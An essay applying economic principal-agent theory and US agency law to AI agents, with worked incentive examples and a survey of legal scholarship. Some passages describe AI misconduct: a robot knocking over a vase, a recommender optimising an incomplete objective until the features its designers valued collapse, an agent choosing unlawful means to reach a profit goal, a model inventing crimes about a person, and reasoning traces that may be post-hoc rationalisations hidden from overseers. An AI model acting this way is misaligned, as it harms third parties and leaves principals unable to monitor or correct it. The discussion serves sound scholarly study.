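# Machine Agents and Human Agents in Principal-Agent Theory: Intention, Accountability and Misbehaviour

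## The principal-agent model and what it assumes about people

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who usually knows more about the work and may have different interests. Patients delegate to physicians, shareholders to managers, and landlords to tenant farmers. Economists developed the modern theory in the 1970s, partly to explain the contracts between such parties and partly to design better ones. The common law of agency, which is older, uses "principal" and "agent" in a narrower sense. Scholars now apply both the theory and the law to machine agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone with limited human involvement.

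### Hidden action and hidden information

Delegation is useful because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that the principal lacks, but that gap also makes the agent hard to check. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) sorts the resulting problems into two types.

In a hidden-action problem, the agent does something the principal cannot observe, typically choosing how hard to work. The result must also depend partly on chance, because otherwise the principal could infer the agent's effort from it. For example, a patient who recovers badly cannot tell whether the physician was careless or the illness was hard to treat.

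In a hidden-information problem, the agent has learned something that the principal has not. The principal may see what the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was right. Arrow's example is a production unit in a planned economy, which knows its own capacity and has a reason to understate it because a low target is easier to meet.

The older names for the two types, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance. Fire insurance creates moral hazard because it makes owners less careful and can even give them a motive for arson. Adverse selection occurs when a life insurer charges everyone the same premium and sells too much cover to people who expect to die young, since buyers know their own risk better than the insurer does. Arrow thought the terms strictly fit only special cases, but economists use them for every case of each type. Adverse selection now commonly means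 that the principal cannot see what kind of agent it is choosing.

Hidden information causes inefficiency even when nobody shirks. Arrow gives the example of a monopoly utility that cannot tell heavy users from light users and designs a package for each. If it charges heavy users the full value of their package, they buy the light one instead, so it has to leave them as much benefit as they would get from the light package. Shrinking the light package makes it less attractive to heavy users, which lets the utility charge them more. If the cut is small enough, the extra revenue from heavy users exceeds what the utility loses on light users. Light users therefore get less service than would be efficient.

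### How the theory arose

People worried that agents would neglect their principals' interests long before economists modelled the problem mathematically. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to guard it as carefully as partners guard their own.

Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, stated the problem in general form. Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for another in some domain of decisions. The two agree on a fee schedule, which fixes the agent's pay according to the payoff. The agent picks the act that suits it best under that schedule, and the principal chooses the schedule with that response in mind. Ross also required that the agent expect at least what the market offers elsewhere. The principal could instead order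 the agent to take a particular act, but Ross argued that this would still require monitoring compliance, which may cost more than it is worth.

Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out that the parties in this early model disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ, and studied a plainer conflict in which the agent would rather work less and the principal cares about the agent's effort only because it affects the payoff.

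Jensen and Meckling (1976) applied the idea to the corporation in *Theory of the Firm*. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. Monitoring, in their sense, includes budgets, pay policies and operating rules. Some residual loss is normal, since removing all of it would cost more than it saved. They argued that such costs arise in every cooperative effort, even when no one is clearly the principal, as in the writing of their own paper.

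The standard treatment of hidden action comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. Write x for the payoff, a for the agent's effort and s(x) for the agent's share. The principal chooses s(x) to maximise its own expected utility, E[G(x − s(x))], under two constraints:

- Participation: E[U(s(x)) − V(a)] ≥ k. The agent's utility from money, U, less its dislike of effort, V, must on average reach the minimum k that it could get elsewhere.
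- Incentive: a is the action that maximises E[U(s(x)) − V(a)]. The agent does what is best for itself under the contract.

When the principal can see a, the incentive constraint drops out. A "forcing contract" penalises any departure from the agreed effort, and the pay can then divide the risk between the parties in the best way. When a is hidden and the agent dislikes risk, Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best available contract falls short of that ideal. It satisfies

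G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a), with μ > 0.

The left side compares how much the principal and the agent each value a little more money. Ideal risk sharing would keep it constant at λ. In the last term, f is the probability density of the payoff and fₐ is the rate at which that density changes with effort, so fₐ/f is positive for results that hard work makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The stronger the evidence a result gives about effort, the further the agent's pay departs from ideal risk sharing. Any further signal about effort, however noisy, can therefore make both parties better off if it provides information about effort that the payoff doesn't.

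Holmström illustrates the loss from hidden effort with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. When effort is visible, the repairman gets a flat fee of 1/4 and supplies effort of 1. When it is hidden, pay under the best contract starts at 1/16 and rises with running time, the repairman supplies half as much effort, and the measure of joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

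### A worked example

A simpler case shows the mechanism without calculus. It takes its yields and odds from the goldmine example in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) and sets the cost of effort at 100.

A project yields 2,000 if it succeeds and 500 if it fails. The probability of success is 2/3 with high effort and 1/3 with low effort. The agent would need 100 to compensate it for high effort and nothing for low effort. It has no wealth, so its pay cannot fall below zero, and no better offer, so it will accept any contract that leaves it no worse off. The principal and the agent are both risk-neutral, so they care only about average payoffs.

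High effort produces (2/3 × 2,000) + (1/3 × 500) = 1,500 on average, and low effort produces 1,000. Since high effort adds 500 and costs 100, it is worth having.

If the principal could see effort, it would pay 100 for high effort and nothing otherwise. That would be just enough for the agent to accept, and the principal would keep 1,400.

With hidden effort a fixed wage achieves nothing, because the agent collects it either way and saves 100 by taking things easy. A principal limited to fixed wages would pay zero and settle for 1,000. To get more, it has to tie pay to the result. Let the agent receive S on success and F on failure. High effort is worth the agent's while if

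(2/3)S + (1/3)F − 100 ≥ (1/3)S + (2/3)F,

which reduces to S − F ≥ 300. The cheapest contract that meets this condition without pushing pay below zero is F = 0 and S = 300. (At exactly 300 the agent is indifferent; by the usual convention it then does what the principal prefers.) Expected pay is 2/3 × 300 = 200, so the principal keeps 1,300. The agent receives 200 on average for work that costs it 100, and the remaining 100 is its agency rent, the part of its gain beyond what was needed to make it take the job.

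Here the two parties together have 1,400 whether or not effort is visible, so hidden action only moves 100 from the principal to the agent. But rent can also destroy value. Suppose success yielded 950 instead of 2,000. High effort would then add 150 on average, which is still more than its cost of 100. But the principal would have to pay an expected 200 to get it, so it would offer nothing and accept low effort, and the parties would jointly forgo 50.

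The agent's lack of money matters as much as the hidden effort. The textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* explains that a risk-neutral agent causes no loss if the principal can shift all the risk onto it. An agent with savings of 100 could agree to receive 200 on success and pay 100 on failure. The gap between the two outcomes is still 300, but average pay is 100 and the principal again gets 1,400.

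### The legal definition of agency

Lawyers mean something more specific by the word. In the United States, the leading statement is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a systematic account of the common law. Courts treat it as authoritative, though it does not bind them. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal shows that it agrees to have an agent act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with it.

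Control means that the principal can give instructions along the way and can end the agent's authority at any time, even in breach of contract. The agent can also renounce the authority. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) describes the agent, in acting on the principal's behalf, as having power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by binding it to a contract, and what the agent knows about its duties generally counts as the principal's knowledge in dealings with outsiders. The parties' own label does not decide whether their relationship is one of agency. If their agreement sets up the structure of agency, a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties does not remove them, according to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*.

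Much of what economists call agency fails the legal test. Arrow treats a careless motorist as the agent and the person he injures as the principal, because the driver's care is hidden and affects the victim's welfare. A lawyer would not, because the victim never agreed to the arrangement and has no control over the driver. Jensen and Meckling regarded the relationship between stockholders and managers as a pure case of agency, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that, under the Restatement, the relationship between shareholders and directors lacks the marks of "true agency". Even people who plainly act for others may not be their agents in law. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined. The US Supreme Court held that they were not the state's agents, because they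 owed it no fiduciary duty and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. Under the Restatement, computer programs cannot be agents either.

The legal concept is in one respect broader than the economic one. It requires neither pay nor a formal contract, and it covers a perfectly loyal agent whom the principal watches constantly, even though an economist would see no problem to solve there.

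Like the bonus in the example, the duty of loyalty also helps to keep the agent acting in the principal's interest. A principal who can rely on it does not have to list every act the agent must avoid, which matters because no real contract covers every contingency. For this reason, Kolt objects to the idea that economists prevent bad conduct while lawyers only deal with its consequences.

### What the model assumes about the agent

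The example works only for a particular kind of agent. The table lists five assumptions and the numbers that depend on each. Each entry in the last column changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Where it enters the example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has interests of its own | It weighs its own pay against its own cost and ignores the yield | An agent that cared only about the yield would work hard for nothing, and the principal would keep 1,500 |
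| It dislikes effort or risk | The cost of 100 | If effort cost the agent nothing, no bonus would be necessary, and the principal would keep 1,500 |
| It can refuse the job | The principal must pay at least 100 for visible effort | A principal who could compel visible effort would keep 1,500 instead of 1,400 |
| It understands the contract | It knows the bonus and knows that effort lifts the odds from 1/3 to 2/3 | An agent who thought that effort lifted the odds only to 1/2 would need a bonus of 600, and the principal would keep 1,100 |
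| Rewards and penalties reach it | The bonus of 300, and the floor of zero on failure | If no reward could reach the agent, it would choose low effort, and the principal would keep 1,000 |

The model's most important assumption about the agent is that they dislike effort. Holmström calls this essential to his result and illustrates it with a limiting case. If the agent did not mind effort up to some level and could not exert more, they would work at that level under an ideal risk-sharing contract, and hidden action would do no harm.

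Risk aversion plays no part in the example as it stands, but it matters once the agent has money to lose. A risk-averse agent with savings would turn down the contract that pays 200 on success and takes 100 on failure, because the average payment of 100 compensates the agent for the effort but not for the risk. The principal therefore has to add a risk premium. *Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter, shows that if the premium is large enough, the principal does better to stop asking for effort that would be worthwhile if the principal could observe it.

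The right to refuse does not affect the bonus of 300, since the agent already gains 100 from that contract. It would matter if the agent had an outside offer worth more than 100. If the offer were worth 150, the principal would have to raise expected pay to 250, for example with a success wage of 375. The principal's profit would then be 1,250 whether or not it could see effort, and the agent's rent would vanish, because rent depends partly on how poor the agent's alternatives are.

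Understanding the contract is a demanding requirement. Ross and Holmström both assume that the parties agree on the probabilities, and the principal must know how the agent would respond to any schedule it might offer. People often fall short of this. Arrow observed that real contracts are far simpler than the theory recommends, and attributed this partly to the cost of stating complicated terms, understanding them and verifying which apply.

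Arrow was also uneasy about rewards that consist only of money. Physicians fit the model almost perfectly, yet their fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice liability gives them a small financial stake in the outcome, but professional ethics, learned in training, and reputation provide much of the discipline. Later theory also looked beyond money. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a career that began with narrow models of performance pay and ended with employees who have several tasks and firms that rely heavily on nonfinancial instruments. These revisions expand the list of things that can motivate an agent, but they keep the assumption that something can.

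### Interest, intention and consciousness

In the model, an interest is something the agent wants for itself and that may differ from what the principal wants. In the example, the agent's interests are money and an easier day. Intention, by contrast, means acting for an end, which can be someone else's. A lawyer who drafts a will intends the estate to go to the client's niece but has no stake in whether she gets it. An interest can also affect behaviour without intention, as when a tired miner slackens without having decided to. The incentive constraint is the same for him as for a colleague who plans to be idle, and the derivation gives a bonus of 300 for both.

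Courts, by contrast, sometimes need to know what an agent intended. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who speeds through his round to get home early and hits a cyclist is pursuing his own interest, but he is still making the employer's deliveries, so the employer would ordinarily be liable. If he had abandoned the round to visit a friend, the employer would have a good defence, though the driver's private interest might be no stronger.

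Economists can assign an interest to something that has no mind, as when they model a firm as maximising profit. Jensen and Meckling warned against reading too much into this. They argued that a firm is a legal fiction through which many individuals contract with one another, and that its behaviour resembles that of a market. People readily credit companies with motivations and intentions, though few would credit the wheat market with them.

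The model also does not require the agent to be conscious, that is, capable of felt experience. Although "disutility" of effort sounds like a feeling, the figure of 100 in the example is only the payment at which the agent would switch from low effort to high. Anything whose choices follow those numbers would respond to the bonus, whether or not it felt tired. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) takes a similarly functional approach to agency in general, dividing it into seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Consciousness is not on the list, and emotion appears only among the additional features of more sophisticated agents. On this account, a sponge larva that swims toward light has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout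 of a room.

Chai and Railton add that, for now, human operators set most of an AI system's goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. The car then acts toward a goal, which is at least part of what intention means. It is still an open question whether the car wants anything for itself that a contract could offer it more or less of.

### Four views of the machine agent

Kolt observes that economic agency theory and the common law of agency both developed around human beings, and writers disagree about how much of either still applies when the agent is a machine. Some regard the machine as an instrument of the people who build and use it, so that only those people are real principals and agents. Rauba and colleagues hold that hidden information and conflicting goals are enough to create a principal-agent problem. Because AI systems can show both, they conclude that the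 tools economists made for human agents apply to machines too. Kolt accepts that machine agents raise the familiar problems but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which were designed for people, will work on them. Some lawyers would treat machine conduct as if it were intentional, or even make the machine itself liable for the harm it causes.

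## The machine as an instrument of the people behind it

The simplest of the four views is that a machine agent is a tool. On this view, a traveller who tells an AI system to book a flight is booking it herself with an elaborate instrument, not delegating the task to the system. Any principal-agent problem is between her and the company that built the system, because the company knows far more than she does about how well it works.

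### The Restatement and its critics

American agency law takes much the same position. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, a principal or an agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Individuals, companies and governments qualify, but animals and inanimate objects do not. In comment e to that section, the American Law Institute grouped software with inanimate objects: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

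An instrument can still change its user's legal position. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) discusses an illustration from the Restatement in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays for it later. He owes the price even when the dog goes unprompted. The law treats him as a buyer who acted through the dog, rather than as a principal on whose behalf the dog acted.

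The Institute gave little support for extending this to computers. Kolt points out that it cited a single article, by Joseph Sommer (2000), and ignored earlier scholarship that took the opposite view. Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, summarises Sommer's reasons: a programmed machine owes no duties, cannot sue or defend a suit, has no will because it only follows its programming, and has no interests of its own. The first two reasons describe the law, which a legislature could change. The other two are claims about machines, and the last would also mean that the economic model does not apply to them, because it requires an agent with interests.

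Kolt describes a disagreement among scholars over whether agency law should apply to computer programs. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the computer as it would treat the human. Matthew Scherer notes that agency law already expects agents to exercise discretion and sometimes to defy instructions, so a program's unpredictability is no reason to exclude it. Anthony Bellia, by contrast, thinks that nobody would recognise the resulting relationship as one of principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern thinks that agency law would needlessly complicate the response to unexpected acts by algorithms. Kolt suggests that a sliding scale might reconcile the two views, with the case for applying agency law growing as systems become more autonomous.

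Kolt and Powell both read the words "at present" as leaving room for a different rule, and Powell thinks the rule should change now. Powell argues that the Institute was considering only automated programs, which can perform complex functions but mostly in structured settings. Autonomous systems can also cope with events nobody anticipated, and Powell would recognise them as persons for the purposes of agency law.

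Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that a program might bind its user to a contract without being a legal person with rights or duties of its own. They compare it to a child, who at common law can make a contract that binds a parent even though she lacks the capacity to bind herself. Seng and Tan reply that even a child must understand enough to consent to acting as an agent and to do what the task requires.

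### The argument from weak AI

Seng and Tan answered claims of machine autonomy more generally. In 2021 they classed all existing electronic agents as "weak AI", which cannot solve an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. They argued that no machine short of "strong AI" truly decides for itself, because it has no desires or preferences and acts within a model whose measure of success people have set.

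This view of what machines can do is out of date. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe agents built on language models as open-ended, with no discrete limit to the actions they can generate. They also cite a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026.

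Desai and Riedl nevertheless hold that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that it is a mistake to equate them with human agents. In computer science, they explain, an agent is an instrument that adds to what a person can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. Software remains an instrument even as it becomes more capable. They also worry that if software became a legal person, companies could use it as a liability shield, much as Air Canada tried to do when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

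Seng and Tan also make an argument that applies regardless of what machines can do. A human agent who exceeds her authority breaks an implied promise to the outsider that she had it, and the outsider can sue her. It is hard to see how software could make such a promise or how anyone could enforce it. Suing the user as the software's owner would make the user both principal and agent, while suing the developer would in effect make software developers agents. Seng and Tan conclude that even a conscious program could not be a legal agent until the law made it a person, and that the law should then also provide a practical way to hold it to its obligations.

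### Fault rules without a guilty mind

Treating machines as tools leaves a gap in the law, which Ayres and Balkin (2024) try to close in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules, including much of criminal law and parts of copyright and free speech law, require proof of a particular state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do. Their argument leaves aside functional accounts of intention, under which some machines might have intentions. If liability depends on intention and a program has none, a company could escape liability by giving the program work that an employee would otherwise have done.

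Ayres and Balkin's remedy relies on two techniques that courts already use for people and corporations. The first is to ascribe intention. If someone acts knowing that the act is substantially certain to injure another person, tort law treats him as having intended the injury. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The second is an objective standard, which compares conduct with that of a reasonable person and ignores what the actor had in mind. A driver who believed he was being careful is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

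How they would apply these techniques depends on what the law requires of a human. If a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would replace that requirement with a duty of reasonable care on the people who design, maintain and implement the program. If the rule is already stricter, requiring reasonable care or the highest care, or imposing liability without fault, they would apply it unchanged.

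Both parts rest on the principle that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting a machine for a human agent. A firm that uses a program to do a fiduciary's work, such as managing a client's money, must therefore give the client the highest care, and train and maintain the program to that standard. A company whose program makes a contract cannot object that it did not know what the program was doing.

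Ayres and Balkin compare a program's users to principals, who answer for what agents do on their behalf. People can also be liable for carelessly designing, training or supervising a program, or for hosting one that they should know may cause harm, but the program itself is never the defendant. Desai and Riedl object that talk of programs having intentions or exercising care leads readers to credit software with human capacities. But they accept that Ayres and Balkin are asking which people should be responsible, so the dispute is largely about vocabulary.

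### Why the law asks about states of mind

Ayres and Balkin think the best reasons for subjective tests are to protect liberty and avoid deterring innocent or valuable conduct. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, people who feared making an honest mistake would say less about public affairs. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors in threat cases to prove something about the speaker's own state of mind.

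These reasons do not apply to machines. A program has no political liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not make it censor itself. Listeners may have an interest in what it produces, but Ayres and Balkin answer that courts do not excuse malicious defamation just because an audience wanted to hear it.

This answer is incomplete because lawsuits, though they cannot frighten a program, can frighten the company that runs it. The company might respond by making its model refuse every question about a politician's past. Ayres and Balkin themselves treat the people behind the machine as the real parties, so the company's caution, and what its users lose because of it, ought to count. They do say that the law should avoid chilling useful innovation, and they think a negligence standard is flexible enough to manage that.

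In Ayres and Balkin's main example, someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and the model invents offences, complete with dates. They compare the model to a defectively designed product. It makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice, and they think comparing it to a careless journalist is also wrong, because a model predicts text and does not investigate sources before publication.

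The designer must therefore take reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output, testing the model and updating it as problems emerge. It must also warn users when the risk of defamation is high, though a warning does not excuse a poor design. Some people will obviously try to use the model to defame others, so the designer must plan for that too. If one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each owes a duty that fits its role.

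The user is a human with intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies if he publishes the list. Ayres and Balkin add that if he wrote the prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, courts should treat that as actual malice. They also say he must take reasonable care in writing the prompt and checking the result, because a reasonable person knows that models make things up. They expected that users might one day be entitled to rely on models that rarely make things up.

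The rule can be harsher on people who use machines than on people who don't. A designer whose carelessness leads a model to produce a false accusation against a senator would be liable, while a reporter who carelessly but honestly publishes the same accusation would not, because carelessness falls short of actual malice.

### The developer as the agent

The person on the list has no contract with the designer and depends on the courts for protection. The user usually does have one, and economists can analyse it with the standard model. Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, make the user the principal and the developer the agent. The AI system is simply what the developer makes. They assume the following:

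- The developer chooses high or low "ethical alignment", e₁ or e₂, which is the effort it puts into making the system serve human ethical objectives. Their example of demanding work is Constitutional AI, a method of training a language model to follow a written set of principles.
- The system produces a benefit π that both parties can observe. Chance plays a part, so any value of π can occur at either level, but high alignment makes larger benefits more likely. Formally, F(π|e₁) ≤ F(π|e₂), where F is the probability that the benefit is π or less.
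- The developer's utility is v(w) − g(e), where w is its reward and g is the burden of alignment work, with g(e₁) > g(e₂). It accepts a contract only if it expects a utility of at least ū.
- The user is risk-neutral and keeps π − w.

If the user can observe alignment, the contract can specify it, and the user only has to find the cheapest reward that the developer will accept. That reward satisfies 1/v′(w(π)) = γ, where γ is a constant. For a risk-averse developer v′ falls as the reward rises, so only one reward meets the condition and the developer receives the same amount whatever the benefit turns out to be:

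w* = v⁻¹(ū + g(e)).

The user has to pay the developer more for high alignment because it takes more work. The user asks for it only if the expected benefit rises by more than the reward does. A risk-neutral developer would also accept a fixed reward, or any other scheme that paid ū + g(e) on average.

When alignment is hidden, a fixed reward fails just as the fixed wage did in the earlier example. Yoo and Giannetti solve this case only for a risk-neutral developer. Their contract is w(π) = π − α, so the developer takes the whole benefit and pays the user a fixed price α. The developer then chooses e to maximise E[π|e] − g(e) − α. Since α is the same at either level, it picks the alignment level e* that the user would have specified. The user sets α as high as the developer will accept:

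α* = E[π|e*] − g(e*) − ū.

Both parties end up exactly as well off as if alignment were observable.

With the numbers from that example, α* is 1,400. The developer makes 600 if the project succeeds and loses 900 if it fails, an average of 100, which just covers its effort. With low effort it would lose 400 on average. The user gets 1,400 either way.

This is the textbook result already described for risk-neutral agents. Yoo and Giannetti's contribution is their choice of parties, which makes the assumptions of agency theory plausible again. A software company wants money, finds alignment work costly, can turn down a contract and is worse off when it has to pay damages. Someone who regards the machine as an instrument can therefore keep the whole theory and apply it to the developer.

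The contract is less realistic because it requires the developer to pay the user and bear all the risk, while a typical subscriber pays the developer a flat fee and keeps any gain or loss. In the model, a flat fee combined with hidden alignment leads the developer to choose e₂. Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that they assume fully rational developers and leave out social pressure and rapid technological change. They also conclude that users share responsibility for monitoring the system and following its design specifications, but the model doesn't establish this because the user in it only offers a contract.

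The contract also does not protect outsiders. The benefit π goes to the user, so neither party has a reason to pay for alignment that only protects other people. Liability of the kind that Ayres and Balkin propose could create a reason. If low effort raised the developer's expected damages by more than 100, the cost of high effort in the example, the developer would choose high effort even for a flat fee.

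### Acts that nobody intended or foresaw

The main objection to treating machines as tools is that they can do things no human intended or foresaw. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user sets the goal, and the system chooses the means, which might be unlawful. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman, who expects the most difficult liability questions to arise when AI systems operate as more than tools, beyond the user's control or direction. Ayres and Balkin's proposals do not obviously cover unforeseen acts, because their presumption of intention extends only to foreseeable consequences and reasonable care mainly concerns foreseeable risks.

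Chesterman does not think that calling the machine a legal agent would help. Principals are not liable for acts that go beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so a user could disown the acts that cause the most trouble and leave responsibility with a machine that cannot bear it.

Seng and Tan reply that even surprising behaviour follows from parameters that people set. The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was lost, at a cost of about $370 million. The cause was at first a mystery, but investigators traced it to an elementary software bug. In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, commentators thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

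They add that a user who carelessly selects, tests, operates or monitors the system can be at fault even without having foreseen the particular act. If the victim cannot tell what went wrong, a court can order the user to disclose how the system works. It may also infer negligence from the accident itself and leave the party that controls the evidence to explain what happened.

Investigators could find the mistake someone had made in the rocket's software, but nobody had made a mistake with AlphaGo. Nobody had chosen its move either, since its designers had given it only the aim of winning. A shared aim may be enough to decide whose act it was. A US appeals court took a similar approach in August 2026, in a narrow ruling on access to a website. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* observes that an agent which chooses the means still pursues an objective that the user supplied.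 But an aim does not establish fault, because a system may hurt someone even when the user chose a harmless aim and took every reasonable precaution.

Chopra and White object that if a program is merely the user's tool, the user bears the cost of every error, including malfunctions that only the operator could have prevented. Their example is a program that bids in eBay auctions. Seng and Tan answer that the auction involves several tools, belonging to the seller, the bidder and eBay. A bidder who enters the wrong maximum price bears the cost of that error, while eBay, which develops and runs all the software, bears the cost of malfunctions.

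People who agree that the machine is a tool can still disagree about how much its user owes. The delivery company in the earlier example had to pay when its careless driver hit a cyclist, even if the company had done nothing wrong. Suppose it replaces the driver with software, selects and monitors that software with reasonable care, and the software makes the same error. On Seng and Tan's account, the company would ordinarily be liable only for its own negligence, so the cyclist would have to seek compensation from the software's maker. The company would have reduced its liability by replacing a person with a machine, which is what Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. Their comparison with principals suggests that the company should pay whenever the software drives worse than a reasonable driver would. If the software drove as well as a reasonable driver and still hit the cyclist, he would recover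 nothing from the company under a negligence standard, just as if a careful human had been driving.

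## The machine as an economic agent like any other

The delivery company in the last example treats its driving software as equipment. An economist could equally treat the software as the company's agent, whatever it is made of, if it has private information and a different goal from the company's.

Rauba and colleagues consider those two conditions sufficient, and they extend the principal-agent model to systems in which the principal is also a machine, such as a language model that splits a job among several other models and combines their answers. They see the first model as a supervisor with subordinates and expect the usual problems of supervision, whereas someone who regards software as an instrument would see one user with a complicated tool.

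The condition that the agent's ends differ from the principal's is the harder one for a machine to meet. A worker has his own interests, but engineers build a machine to serve a purpose, so it isn't obvious where a conflict would come from.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

One view is that nobody can completely state a machine's purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions in training. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, since designers overlook circumstances, limit the effort they spend, and have some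 goals that no known training method can instil. Drafters and designers also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them when they know more.

On this account, some conflict between machine and principal is normal, as it is between people, and need not be a sign of careless engineering. Any difference between the machine's reward and what the principal values is enough to cause it, even if the machine has no wishes of its own.

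Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on 1991 work by the economists Holmström and Paul Milgrom on rewards that cover only part of a job. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a principal may do better to weaken the incentive for a task it can measure, because a strong incentive draws the agent away from tasks it cannot measure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formally models the same problem for machines. A human cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. In the paper's example, the designers of a content-recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They value the sum of these four features, and the squares of the four cannot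 add up to more than 100.

Suppose that the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and that no feature can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two features at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start, so the designers would have been better off not running the system.

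Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed and incomplete objective eventually makes the human worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, if the omitted features can fall far enough. The human can avoid this by revising the objective at intervals, which in the illustration would mean stepping in when the features are near 5. The principal can lose everything it cares about even though the robot in the model does not dislike work and has no goal except the one it received.

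The comparison with contracts fails because a human agent fills in terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for the boxes it moves. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human mover on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she would read into her contract an implied term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed.

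Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers could fix this by giving the robot a list of human norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind about the vase, unless perhaps it was sacred. They propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count the predicted condemnation as a loss. They think that external penalties, such as damages or the loss of future business, would be hard to carry over to machines, but that guilt and shame have a natural counterpart in a negative weight on actions people would judge wrongful.

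A machine agent must be able to predict what people would object to, and it must also take that prediction into account when it acts. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a current one could very probably predict that people would object to a broken vase, but that prediction may not affect what it does next. The standard principal-agent model includes neither requirement because it assumes an agent who already lives among other people. A contract that works for a person may therefore fail for a machine on identical terms.

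### Private information in language-model agents

Conflicting ends do little harm if the principal can see everything and step in. Rauba and colleagues identify three reasons why the principal of a language-model agent cannot:

- **Context windows.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Each agent in a group works from its own instructions, documents and tool results, and the supervisor cannot hold all of them at once.
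- **Opaque parameters.** Anyone with access to a model can read the numbers that determine its behaviour, but can seldom work out what computation they carry out.
- **Reasoning traces.** Models often produce intermediate reasoning that the principal never sees. The explanation that comes with the answer may be a later rationalisation, and some newer designs reason in internal numbers and not in words.

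The contents of the context window are the closest match to what economists mean by private information. A used-car seller who knows the gearbox is faulty can decide whether to mention it, and a machine agent can likewise use or omit a document that only it has read. Opaque parameters are a weaker match. They leave the principal ignorant, but the model may also be unable to report or exploit what they encode, so neither party might know it.

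Rauba and colleagues argue that the principal cannot rely on recording everything, because someone still has to read the record, and that there is little point in delegating a job if checking it takes longer than doing it. A supervising model can read faster than a person, but it also has a limited context window and tends to lose track of details in long texts.

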